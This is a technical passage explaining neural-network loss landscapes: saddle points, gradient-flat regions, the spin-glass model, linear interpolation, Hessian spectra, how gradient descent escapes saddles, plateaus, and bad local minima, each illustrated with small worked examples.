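Gradient descent moves away from saddle points, so it is poorly suited to finding them. To find them, Dauphin and colleagues used Newton's method, which divides the slope in each eigenvector direction by the curvature in that direction. For the function x₁² − x₂², start at (1, 0.1). The gradient is (2, −0.2), and a gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 leads to (0.8, 0.12), which is closer to the saddle in x₁ but farther from it in x₂. Newton's method divides the gradient components by the curvatures 2 and −2 and lands on the saddle at the origin. Near any critical point, Newton's method moves toward that point regardless of its index.

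They used small networks and shrank the images in CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to 10 by 10 pixels so that they could calculate the whole Hessian. For MNIST, they ran 200 searches. Half started from random weights, and half started from weights that a network had reached during its first 20 passes over the data, plus a little random noise. For CIFAR-10, they trained 100 networks for between 10 and 300 passes and then switched each to Newton's method.

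The points they found lay along a curve on which the share of negative eigenvalues rose with the error. As the error rose, the distribution of eigenvalues shifted towards negative values, as it does on random surfaces, but it was not a semicircle and had a large peak at zero.

Dauphin and colleagues also proposed dividing the gradient by the absolute value of the curvature, so that the step keeps Newton's scaling but always goes downhill. They tried this "saddle-free" method on an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, with seven hidden layers. Stochastic gradient descent stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0, and switching to the new method reduced the error to 0.57, below the previous best of 0.69. The stall was not at a bad local minimum, since a local method found a way down. It may not have been at a saddle point either, because gradient descent also slows on a gentle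 slope.

### Flat gradients instead of zero gradients

The measurements depend on the searches having reached critical points, and Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, found that such searches often stop elsewhere. A search for critical points in effect tries to make the gradient shorter, and it can get stuck in a local minimum of the gradient's length. One of their examples has this function as its first part:

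g(x) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x

The slope is x³ − 6x + 9, which is zero only at x = −3. A search that starts at x = 2, where the slope is 5, can reduce the slope by moving left until it reaches x = √2 ≈ 1.41, where the slope is 3.34. The slope is greater just to either side, so the search stops there, even though the slope is not zero. With many parameters, the same thing can happen wherever the Hessian times the gradient is zero. Frye and colleagues call these points gradient-flat, because the loss is locally linear in the direction of the gradient.

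They first tested a Newton-type method on a linear network, whose critical points are known exactly, and it worked. Then they ran it 100 times on a small autoencoder with two hidden layers and nonlinear units, trained on 10,000 digit images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. Only 14 per cent of the runs ended at a likely critical point, where the squared length of the gradient was below 10^−10. Another 28 per cent ended at gradient-flat points above that cutoff, and the other 58 per cent at neither. In 89 runs, the search passed through at least one strongly gradient-flat point.

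Plotting the loss against the index at the most gradient-flat point of each run reproduced the rising curve of Dauphin and colleagues, even though most of these points were not critical. The few likely critical points did not follow the curve. They had the same loss as a network with every parameter at zero, and their index was low but not zero.

Dauphin and colleagues did not report how small a gradient they required, or other details that Frye and colleagues needed to repeat the experiment exactly. Frye and colleagues inferred from a related plot that the original searches may have stopped at gradients only about ten times smaller than those seen in training. The rising curve is still good evidence that places with a small gradient and a high loss tend to curve downwards in many directions, which matters for training. But it is weak evidence about critical points, and it cannot rule out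 local minima with high loss.

### The spin-glass model

Choromanska and colleagues tried to supply the missing theory by deriving a random surface from a network. The output of a ReLU network without biases is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input value multiplied by the weights along it, or zero if any unit on the path is off. This sum resembles the energy of a spin glass, a physics model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. Mathematicians had already worked out the critical points of that energy.

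The derivation needs several assumptions that real networks violate:

- Every path has its own independent, normally distributed input. A version of the digit classifier with one output has 23,520 paths but only 784 pixels, and each pixel feeds 30 of the paths.
- Every path is on with the same probability, regardless of the input.
- The network has very few distinct weights, spread evenly over its connections. For the one-output classifier, the model has about 153 weights (the square root of 23,520) in place of 23,550. In support, Choromanska and colleagues cite studies that found up to 95 per cent of parameters redundant, but this would mean more than 99 per cent.
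- The sum of the squared weights is fixed.

With these assumptions, the loss of a network with H layers of weights becomes, apart from constants,

L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X(i₁,…,i_H) · w(i₁) ⋯ w(i_H)

where Λ is the number of distinct weights, the X's are independent standard normal numbers, and the sum runs over all ways of picking H weights in order. When Λ is large, the low critical points form layers. At the bottom is a band that contains only minima. Above it is a band with minima and saddles that have one negative eigenvalue, then a band with up to two, and so on. All of this lies below the level −2Λ√((H−1)/H), which is about −1.63Λ for three layers of weights. Above that level, practically every critical point is a saddle with many negative eigenvalues. *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields* (2025) derives a similar layering for random surfaces over flat regions,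 provided that the region is large enough.

In this picture, gradient descent easily passes the high saddles and stops near the top of the layered band. Reaching the global minimum from there would take exponentially long, because the search would have to climb over barriers that grow with Λ. Choromanska and colleagues argue that missing the global minimum does not matter, since it often overfits.

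"The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks" reports a test of its theory on MNIST images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, with 1,000 networks trained at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units. After the test losses were rescaled to make the sizes comparable, small networks quite often ended with high losses, while the losses of large networks were close together. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 at 25 hidden units to 0.41 at 500, so among large networks a slightly lower training loss was a weaker predictor of performance on new data.

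For the smaller networks they also calculated the Hessian where training ended, and at most about 1 per cent of its eigenvalues were negative. Frye and colleagues' objection does not apply to these measurements, because they do not depend on a search for critical points. However, an endpoint with any negative eigenvalues is not strictly a local minimum. A network with 100 inputs, 25 hidden units and ten outputs has about 2,800 parameters, so 1 per cent would be about 28 directions of downward curvature.

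The experiments support the claim that larger networks are easier to train, but they don't show that the spin glass is the reason, since other theories predict the same thing. Choromanska and colleagues called their own assumptions "possibly unrealistic". Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, describe them as very strong, and extended the analysis to units other than ReLU. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work has mostly stopped deriving networks from spin glasses and instead uses spin-glass-like surfaces to test gradient descent. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, note that nobody has verified the assumptions for practical networks.

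### A straight line from start to finish

Goodfellow and colleagues used a simpler test, which needs neither the Hessian nor critical points. They took a network's initial setting θ₀ and its trained setting θ₁ and calculated the loss at evenly spaced points on the line between them:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, for α from 0 to 1

They did this for seven models, including fully connected networks, a convolutional image classifier and a recurrent language model. In nearly all of them, the loss fell smoothly along the line. They checked one network more finely, at 200 points, and found no hidden bumps. They concluded that gradient descent succeeds because these tasks are "relatively easy to optimize".

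One exception was the convolutional network, which had a wide, low barrier near its starting point. The line for one generative model had a second local minimum with a high error, but training had stayed well away from it. For one of the digit classifiers, a steep obstacle confined training to a narrow canyon away from the line. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that they had studied only networks that perform very well, which people may have adjusted until training became easy.

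A barrier on a straight line between two solutions does not mean that they lie in separate regions of the landscape, as their smallest example shows. The network has two weights and the loss (1 − w₁w₂)². The loss is zero at (2, ½) and (½, 2), but 0.32 halfway between them, at (1.25, 1.25). Yet both solutions lie on the curve w₂ = 1/w₁, along which the loss is zero everywhere. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the loss is (1 − α²)², where α is the fraction of the way along, and it falls smoothly from 1 to 0. This does not show that gradient descent could find that line, because choosing it requires knowing the trained weights in advance.

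Frankle (2020) repeated the experiment on larger networks in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*. On MNIST, the loss again fell smoothly. For two standard classifiers on CIFAR-10, the loss stayed near its starting value for most of the line and dropped only near the end. For a larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, the loss did not drop at any of the 100 points before the end.

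Frankle also drew lines from later points in training to the final setting. Barriers first appeared on lines starting at about step 16 of 62,560 on CIFAR-10 and step 256 of 112,590 on ImageNet. They disappeared on lines starting after about 2,000 to 8,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and 50,000 on ImageNet. The smooth lines from random starting weights may thus reflect how bad those weights are more than how easy the rest of training is.

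*Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) found that several common training choices reliably produce networks whose loss does not fall steadily along the straight line from their initial weights to their trained weights. When the loss does fall steadily, it also does so along lines from unrelated random starting points to the same trained weights, so we can't infer much from this about the path that training took.

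Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, varied the starting weights, data, learning rate and architecture and found no reliable link between test accuracy and the shape of the loss along the line from the starting weights to the trained weights. Training on less data, for example, could remove the barriers and make the network worse. In one experiment they restarted training from the top of a barrier, where the loss was higher than at the random start. Training was faster and reached better test accuracy than before, and the new line had no barrier.

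### The curvature of trained networks

Researchers can avoid the search for critical points by measuring the Hessian wherever training happens to end. The digit classifier's Hessian has about 570 million entries, so for anything larger they never write the matrix out. They multiply it by chosen vectors v, using two gradient calculations for each product:

Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)) / 2ε

The Lanczos algorithm then estimates the spread of the eigenvalues from a modest number of such products.

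*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) reviews a consistent pattern in trained networks. Most eigenvalues of the Hessian are close to zero, and a few are positive and much larger. In classifiers, the number of these large eigenvalues is close to the number of classes. According to Huang and Deng, the near-zero group has more extreme values than standard random-matrix theory predicts.

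Splitting the Hessian into two parts explains some of this. For a network with one output f and a squared error, each example with target t contributes

2 ∇f ∇fᵀ + 2(f − t) ∇²f

The first part never curves downwards. All the negative curvature comes from the second part, which shrinks as the errors f − t shrink. This explains why negative eigenvalues become rarer as the loss falls, and much more simply than random surfaces do. The first part also explains some of the flatness. Each example adds curvature to it in only one direction, so with more parameters than examples, many directions get no curvature from it. But Arjevani points out that the group of eigenvalues near zero persists when the examples outnumber the parameters, and even in very small networks.

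His own explanation is symmetry. He finds a more symmetric reference setting near a trained network, usually by slightly changing the architecture or the data, and this symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be zero or exactly equal. On a task with k classes, one eigenvalue at the reference setting occurs k − 1 times. Moving back to the real network breaks the symmetry and splits this eigenvalue into k − 1 outliers, which would explain why the number of outliers follows the number of classes. He works this out in detail for networks with three layers of weights on artificial data, and only sketches how it extends to transformers, the architecture of current language models.

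Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, measured the curvature of large language models directly by spreading the calculation over many processors. One Hessian–vector product for a model with 32 billion parameters took about 22 seconds on eight GPUs. The largest model they examined, OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, had very large negative eigenvalues. They call this result only indicative, because it rests on ten Lanczos steps and a small collection of Wikipedia text. The model was also not trained to minimise the loss on that text alone, so there is no reason to expect it to be at a minimum of that loss. If the result holds for the real training loss, one of the most capable kinds of network is not at a local minimum, good or bad, when training stops.

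## How gradient descent leaves saddle points (from 2015)

Saddle points slow gradient descent far more often than they stop it. The gradient is zero at the saddle point, but if the weights are slightly to one side in a downhill direction, a small gradient moves them away. The escape time depends on how close training comes to the saddle and how sharply the loss curves downwards there.

### How long an escape takes

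The origin is a saddle point of

f(x, y) = ½(x² − λy²)

with an upward curvature of 1 along x and a downward curvature of λ along y. The line y = 0 is a ridge, and gradient descent started exactly on it slides into the saddle and stays there. The gradient is (x, −λy), so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the two coordinates to

x → 0.9x and y → (1 + 0.1λ)y

While x shrinks, y grows exponentially. Suppose training starts 10⁻⁶ off the ridge and escapes when y reaches 1. With λ = 1, escaping takes ln(10⁶)/ln(1.1), or about 145 steps. With λ = 0.001, it takes about 138,000, because the number of steps is roughly proportional to 1/λ.

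Both of these saddles are strict, meaning they have a direction of negative curvature. If the function falls along y like −¼y⁴ instead, the saddle is degenerate. Gradient descent then updates y to y + 0.1y³, which moves it by only 10⁻⁷ at y = 0.01.

| Starting distance from the ridge | Strict, λ = 1 | Strict, λ = 0.001 | Degenerate, −¼y⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48 steps | 46,000 steps | 50,000 steps |
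| 10⁻⁶ | 145 steps | 138,000 steps | 5 × 10¹² steps |

From a distance of 0.01, the degenerate saddle delays training about as long as the weakly curved strict one. Starting ten times nearer the ridge adds a fixed number of steps at a strict saddle but multiplies the number by 100 at this degenerate one. For a function that falls like −yᵏ/k, with k above 2, escaping from a distance y₀ takes roughly y₀^−(k−2)/(0.1(k − 2)) steps, so flatter saddles take many more steps to escape.

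### Almost every start avoids a strict saddle

The ridge in this example is a line in a plane, so a randomly chosen start has zero probability of lying exactly on it. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved that gradient descent from a random start likewise has zero probability of converging to any given strict saddle of a function f, if f has continuous second derivatives and its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. The proof requires a learning rate η below 1/L and a starting distribution that gives zero probability to any region of zero volume.

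Close to a strict saddle, the settings from which gradient descent converges to it lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, which therefore has zero volume. This follows from the stable manifold theorem of dynamical systems theory. Training usually starts far away, though, so the proof must also rule out distant settings that land on the surface later. If two settings x and y led to the same next setting, then

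‖x − y‖ = η‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ ηL‖x − y‖

which is impossible for different settings when ηL is below 1. Each step therefore has an inverse, which Lee and colleagues show to be smooth. Running the surface backwards through any number of steps gives more sets of zero volume, and all of them together still have zero volume.

If gradient descent converges, it converges to a local minimum with probability one, provided that every saddle is strict and the saddles are countable. The saddles of neural networks usually form continuous families, which are uncountable, but *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the theorem to them. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) covers related algorithms, such as block coordinate descent, which updates one group of parameters at a time. *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle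 points* (2019) raises the limit on the learning rate to 2/L, provided the set of degenerate points is small enough.

The function x³ shows why the saddle must be strict. Gradient descent that starts slightly to the right of zero moves left more and more slowly and never gets past zero, although the function keeps falling on the other side. Half of all nearby starting points get stuck this way. Lee and colleagues point out that some such condition is unavoidable in the worst case, because it can be NP-hard to tell whether a degenerate critical point is a local minimum.

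Ordinary training often violates the theorem's conditions. The XOR network's all-zero saddle is degenerate, ReLU networks have no second derivatives at their corners, and training at the edge of stability uses learning rates well above 1/L. The theorem also doesn't limit how long gradient descent may take to escape a saddle.

### Why a little noise helps

Without noise, an escape can take exponentially long, even from an ordinary random start. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017), Du, Lee and colleagues built a smooth function of d parameters on which gradient descent passes d saddle points in a row before it reaches a local minimum. While gradient descent is near one saddle, the loss curves upwards in the directions that lead away from all the later saddles, which pulls the parameters towards the ridges of those saddles.

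In a simplified version with the numbers used above, every upward curvature is 1, every downward curvature is −1, and descent starts 0.1 away from each ridge. Leaving the first saddle takes 24 steps, during which the distance from the second ridge shrinks by a tenth per step, so leaving the second saddle takes 51 steps. The third takes 107, and the twentieth takes about 34 million.

Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent on their function, started at a point drawn uniformly from a cube, stays away from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in d. This happens with probability one for any learning rate up to 1/L, and nearly the same result holds for normally distributed starting points. In *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, Zuo (2020) found similar behaviour in a function of only two parameters. These functions were designed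 to be difficult, and nobody has shown that training losses contain such sequences of saddles.

Rong Ge and colleagues proved in 2015 that gradient descent with random noise at every step escapes strict saddles in polynomial time, but the number of steps grew at least as fast as d⁴. In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) added noise only when the gradient was small and the algorithm had added none for a while. The algorithm then moves the setting to a random point in a small ball around the current one and continues with ordinary gradient descent.

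Their proof uses the fact that the settings from which gradient descent gets stuck form a thin band. In the example with λ = 1, every setting more than 10⁻⁶ from the ridge escapes within 145 steps. If a random kick puts y anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01, the chance of landing inside that band is one in 10,000, and allowing 24 more steps reduces that chance tenfold.

The number of parameters has little effect on the escape time because y grows exponentially. A kick spread evenly over d directions moves the setting about 1/√d of the kick's length in each one. This adds 53 steps to the escape for the digit classifier, which has 23,860 parameters, and about 150 for a model with 2.8 trillion.

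The full theorem requires that neither the gradient nor the Hessian change too quickly. Let L again limit the change in the gradient, let ρ do the same for the Hessian, and let Δ be the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Jin and colleagues' algorithm then needs a number of steps of order LΔ/ε², multiplied by a factor that grows like the fourth power of log d, to reach a point where

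‖∇f‖ ≤ ε and no curvature is below −√(ρε)

Apart from the logarithms, this is the same bound as for just reaching a small gradient. Going from the digit classifier to 2.8 trillion parameters multiplies the logarithmic factor by at most about 65, while d⁴ grows by a factor of about 10³². This assumes that L and ρ stay the same, which they may not.

Weakly curved saddles can meet the second condition. With ρ = 1, excluding the saddle with λ = 0.001 requires ε below 10⁻⁶, which puts 1/ε² above 10¹². All degenerate saddles meet the condition, however small ε is.

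Ordinary minibatch training already has noise from random sampling, but Lee and colleagues caution that this noise often does not vary enough in every direction and may miss the direction of escape. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) proves a bound of order 1/ε⁴, again almost independent of dimension, for stochastic gradient descent with a suitable extra perturbation. So the theorems justify adding noise more clearly than they explain why training works without it.

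### Plateaus and the saddles of smaller networks

When a network starts from small weights, its loss often falls in sudden drops separated by long plateaus. Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari showed in 2000 that the critical points of a small network reappear in every larger one, which is one reason for this pattern.

Suppose a network with one hidden unit has input weights u and output weight v that minimize its loss. If we add a second unit with the same input weights and split the output weight between the two as γv and (1 − γ)v, the larger network computes the same function. The slopes of the loss are still zero, because those for both output weights equal the small network's, and those for the two sets of input weights are γ and 1 − γ times the small network's. This is true for every γ, so the small network's optimum becomes a line of critical points. They are usually saddles, because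 the extra unit could lower the loss if it differed from the first.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extended the construction to convolutional and attention-based networks and showed how training moves between these saddles. Identical units stay identical during training, so a network that contains some keeps behaving like one with fewer units. Training that starts close to such a state can stay close to it until it nears the best setting of the smaller network, which is a saddle of the full one. It then leaves along a path on which the network acts as if it had one more unit, and the process repeats. Zhang and colleagues call the number of units needed to express the current function the network's effective width, and in their account the function becomes more complex at each drop in the loss.

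Linear networks show this most clearly. Their target is a matrix, which one can split into separate components of different strengths, the singular values s. With two layers and small, suitably aligned starting weights, the learned strength w of each component follows

dw/dt = 2(s − w)w

At first, w grows at a rate proportional to its size, and it stops growing at w = s. If w starts at 0.001, a component with s = 4 is half learned at time 1.04, one with s = 1 at 3.45 and one with s = 0.25 at 11.0. The loss therefore falls in steps, with a plateau near a saddle before the network learns each new component.

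Minibatch noise does not change this order much. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, derived an equation for each component that includes the noise and found that training still learns the stronger components first, although each takes longer. The derivation assumes aligned and balanced weights, but the pattern also appeared in experiments without these assumptions.

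In networks whose output depends on the square of each unit's input weights, including a simplified form of attention, the plateaus have another cause. The units themselves grow at different speeds, roughly as

dv/dt = v², with the solution v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t)

If two units start at 0.001 and 0.0008, the first reaches 1 at time 999, when the second is still at 0.004. The network therefore learns one unit at a time, or one head at a time in attention.

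Zhang and colleagues made several predictions from this difference and confirmed them in simulations. Adding units hardly affects the plateaus of a linear network, but it shortens those of the simplified attention model, because the largest starting values lie closer together. Making all the singular values equal removes every plateau of the linear network except the first, but the attention model keeps its plateaus. Larger random starting weights shorten the plateaus in both models.

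The theory has limits. Zhang and colleagues analysed the dynamics only for two-layer networks, and their analysis is partly informal. Networks with tanh units, whose output levels off smoothly at −1 and 1, probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. Large, independently drawn starting weights almost never put a network close to a state in which it acts like a smaller one.

In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, Maleknia and Sato (2026) nevertheless describe a tanh network with only two hidden units that passes through a plateau where it acts like a smaller network. They also prove that if the training labels contain noise, parameter settings that exactly match the true function are almost never critical points of the training loss. Training may pass close to such a setting before it goes on to fit the noise.

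### How depth lengthens the first plateau

A deep network with small starting weights begins near the all-zero saddle, and the more small layers it has, the flatter that saddle is. Consider a chain of single weights, of which r start at the same small value ε while the product of the others is about 1. The slope for each small weight contains the product of the other small weights, so at first

dw/dt = Γw^(r−1)

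where Γ is the strength of the correlation between input and target. With Γ = 1, the time for w to reach 0.1 is as follows.

| Small layers r | Start at 0.01 | Start at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

When two layers have small weights, the saddle is strict, and the time gradient descent takes to leave it grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks. The saddle is degenerate when r ≥ 3 layers have small weights, and the time then grows like 1/ε^(r−2).

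Rawal and DeWeese (2026) proved in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* that the same law holds, up to a constant factor, for full networks with smooth nonlinear units such as tanh. The total number of layers and their width affect only the constant. In experiments with one to six small layers, they fitted the constant at one starting scale and used it to predict the escape times at the others, which closely matched the measured times. Standard methods of choosing starting weights keep the layers at a scale near 1, so they avoid most of this delay.

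They also found that a network with a single output leaves the first saddle only once, even if the target contains several features. The features start to grow together, in proportions that the data fix in advance. This is consistent with the linear example, where separate drops require several outputs.

*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proved that in ReLU networks, the best direction for escaping the saddle point where all weights are zero is biased toward low rank in the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value of the weight matrix is at least ℓ^¼ times any other, so in layer 16 it is at least twice as large.

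Rawal and DeWeese's law applies only if Γ is positive, so that each input's correlation with the target provides an initial signal for learning. For parity with uniformly random inputs, Γ is zero, so the law gives no estimate of the escape time.

### An optimiser that avoids saddles

Muon, an optimiser that became popular for training language models, changes the size of the steps near a saddle by setting all the nonzero singular values of each weight matrix's gradient to about 1. A component with a tiny slope then moves as fast as one with a steep slope. For a single weight, every step has the same length, so with a learning rate of 0.1 such a method would move y from 10⁻⁶ to 1 in ten steps in every example in the first table, including the degenerate one.

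*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version of Muon without momentum. In linear networks, gradient descent learns the components one after another, passing a saddle each time, and each component takes time proportional to 1/s. Simplified Muon avoids these saddles and learns all the components at once, at the same speed. In simplified attention, it also learns all the heads together.

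The speed can lead to worse results on new data. In one test, Dragutinović and colleagues gave a linear network seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, all linked by the same simple rule, but trained it on only 14 of the 49 pairings. Stochastic gradient descent and simplified Muon both fitted the training data. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent also got the unseen pairings right, while the one trained with simplified Muon had memorised the pairings it had seen.

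A second test used images of handwritten digits with one extra pixel whose position revealed the digit. When the pixel was faint, stochastic gradient descent relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did and did better on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better, because stochastic gradient descent first learned the strongest feature, which was now the pixel. So saddles delay training, but the order in which they make the network learn features can help or hurt, depending on which features are strongest.

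### When training ends at a saddle

Most of this theory describes delays, but Rangwani (2024), in *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data*, reports a case in which training ended at a saddle point. Image datasets often contain many examples of a few classes and very few of the rest, and a common remedy is to give errors on the rare classes more weight in the loss. Networks trained this way reached a saddle point instead of a minimum for the rare classes, and did poorly on new examples of them. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for settings whose neighbours also have low loss, considerably improved the results on the rare classes.

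The finding concerns the loss on the rare classes. A setting can be a saddle of that part of the loss and still be a minimum of the whole loss, if the loss on the common classes curves upwards strongly enough in the same directions. The remedy is also indirect evidence, because sharpness-aware minimisation both favours flat regions and helps training out of saddles, and either effect might improve accuracy. Still, the result fits the small amounts of negative curvature that Choromanska and colleagues measured at the end of training, and it suggests that the average loss can be low even when training has stopped too early on a group of examples.

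### Flat saddles without bad minima

Furman and colleagues found that tasks can be hard without having bad local minima in a class of models called tree tensor networks. A tree tensor network consists of nodes arranged in a tree. Each node receives vectors from the nodes below it and passes one vector up. A node's output is linear in each of its inputs separately, as the product ab is linear in a and in b. The trainable parameters are the coefficients of these maps. If every node has a single input, the tree is a chain and the model is a deep linear network.

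Branching lets the model compute logic. Represent 0 by the vector (1, 0) and 1 by (0, 1). A node that receives (a₀, a₁) and (b₀, b₁) computes XOR if its output is

(a₀b₀ + a₁b₁, a₀b₁ + a₁b₀)

For the inputs 0 and 1 this gives (0, 1), which stands for 1. A tree of such nodes computes the parity of any number of inputs. More generally, these networks can express any logical formula that uses each input at most once. Since they can express every parity function, they can express functions that gradient descent cannot learn in polynomial time.

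Yet for every target that the network can express, including parity, every local minimum that is a minimum-norm setting is a global minimum with zero loss. A minimum-norm setting has the smallest sum of squared parameters among the settings that compute the same function. For example, (1, 1) and (2, ½) give the same product w₁w₂, but only the first is minimum-norm. Gradient descent with very small steps stays at minimum-norm settings if it starts at one, and a penalty on the squared parameters draws training towards them. For settings that are not minimum-norm and do not fit the target, Furman and colleagues proved the weaker result that some path leads to lower loss without the loss ever rising along the way.

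The remaining obstacles are saddles. Every critical point that is not a global minimum is rank-deficient, meaning that some connection in the tree has a lower rank than its size allows. At such a point the network acts like a smaller one, as ordinary networks do at embedded saddles. Furman and colleagues used Lean to check this theorem and the one on minimum-norm minima.

For parity of n inputs, they examined the setting in which every coefficient is ½. The network then outputs (½, ½) whatever the input, which is the best possible guess for a network that ignores its inputs. They proved that this is a saddle of order at least n/2. Within a small region around it, moving a distance r can lower the loss by at most

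C·r^(n/2 + 1)

for some constant C. A strict saddle is of order 1, and the fall like −¼y⁴ is of order 3.

The exponent comes from the structure of parity, which can't be predicted better than chance if even one input is left out. In a balanced tree, each of the n/2 bottom nodes reads two inputs, so all of them must begin to distinguish their inputs before the output carries any information about parity. The top node must also begin to distinguish the two possible answers. The improvement is therefore a product of these n/2 + 1 small changes.

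With 16 inputs, moving 0.01 from the saddle lowers the loss by at most C × 10⁻¹⁸. The one-dimensional function −y⁹/9 has an equally flat saddle, and gradient descent starting 0.01 away takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ steps to leave it, or about four and a half years at a million steps a second. For the equivalent function with 32 inputs, it takes about 7 × 10²⁹ steps. These times apply only to the one-dimensional functions, since Furman and colleagues did not calculate how long training takes to leave the network's saddle or how often it comes close.

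The result shows that a model can be hard to train even when its loss landscape has no bad minima. Furman and colleagues conjecture that other hard targets also create flat saddles, but they proved it only for parity.

In an ordinary network, a hidden unit usually feeds many units in the next layer, while a node in the tree feeds only one. Ordinary units also apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and training uses a finite sample, whereas the theorems concern the squared error averaged over all possible inputs. Furman and colleagues show that relaxing their conditions can introduce bad minima, so the guarantee against them does not automatically carry over to ordinary networks. One possible way to extend the result is through networks that multiply pairs of signals, which are equivalent to tree tensor networks with an added operation that copies a signal.

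The other half has some independent support from Shoshani and Shamir's theorem on parity for ordinary ReLU networks. The tiny gradients in that theorem cover most of the region where training starts, not only the area near one particular saddle, so they may be the more serious obstacle in practice.

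## When bad local minima trap training (from 2016)

Gradient descent can spend a long time near a saddle point, but there is always a direction there that lowers the loss. At a bad local minimum, no small step lowers it. Whether training ends at one depends on the network and the task, and the simplest networks have no bad local minima.

### Why linear networks are safe

The units of a linear network add up their weighted inputs and apply no nonlinear function. The smallest one with a hidden unit multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Fitting it to an example with input 1 and target y gives the loss

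L = (ab − y)²

The loss (ab − y)² has slopes 2(ab − y)b for a and 2(ab − y)a for b. Both are zero when ab = y, where the loss is zero, and when a = b = 0. At the origin, the second derivatives in a and in b are 0 and the mixed derivative is −2y, so the Hessian has eigenvalues 2y and −2y. If y is not zero, the origin is a strict saddle, and if y is zero, the origin fits the example exactly. Every local minimum is therefore global. The loss is still not convex, because with y = 1 it is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 halfway between them.

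Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that every local minimum is global in linear networks with one hidden layer and squared error. Their proof covers networks with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, a narrower hidden layer, and data that meet mild conditions. They stated without proof that the same holds for deeper networks. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved this for any depth and layer widths. He assumes that the network has no more outputs than inputs and that the matrices XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, where X holds the inputs and Y the targets. He also assumes that the best linear predictions vary by a different amount along each of their principal directions. He considers these conditions easy to satisfy in practice.

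In linear networks with one hidden layer, all saddles are strict, but with two or more hidden layers, some are degenerate, such as the origin of (abc − y)². Deep linear networks, like the tree tensor networks in the previous section, can therefore be slow to train even though they have no bad minima.

*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result from squared error to any convex differentiable loss, for networks whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the input or the output layer. If the convex loss has corners, a deep linear network can have bad local minima.

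These theorems are a limited guide to ordinary networks, because a linear network of any depth computes only a linear function. Even with a bias, the best linear function for XOR outputs 0.5 for every input. A linear network trained on XOR has no bad local minima, but even its global minimum has a loss of 0.25. Kawaguchi extended his theorem to ReLU networks by keeping the spin-glass model's assumption that every path is on with the same probability, regardless of the input. Averaged over which paths are on, such a network is linear. But a ReLU network can compute XOR because its units switch on for some inputs and off for others, and the assumption removes that dependence on the input.

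### How a single unit gets stuck

A single ReLU unit, f(x) = max(0, wx + b), can have a bad local minimum. Suppose it must fit two examples, with target 1 at x = 1 and target 2 at x = 2. The setting w = 1, b = 0 fits both exactly. At w = −1, b = 0, wx + b is negative for both examples, so the unit outputs 0 twice and the mean squared error is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. A small change to w or b leaves both outputs at 0. The gradient is therefore zero throughout the region where w + b and 2w + b are both negative, and practitioners call a unit in this region dead.

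This problem also has bad minima where the unit fits one example and is off for the other:

| w | b | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −4 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

In the second row, a small change cannot switch the unit on at x = 1, and the unit already fits the other example perfectly, so no small change lowers the loss. The same reasoning applies to the third row.

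If w and b are drawn independently from normal distributions with mean zero and equal spread, the unit starts dead in about 45 per cent of runs. A network that adds the outputs of ten such units still has a flat region where all ten are dead, but only about one run in 3,000 starts there.

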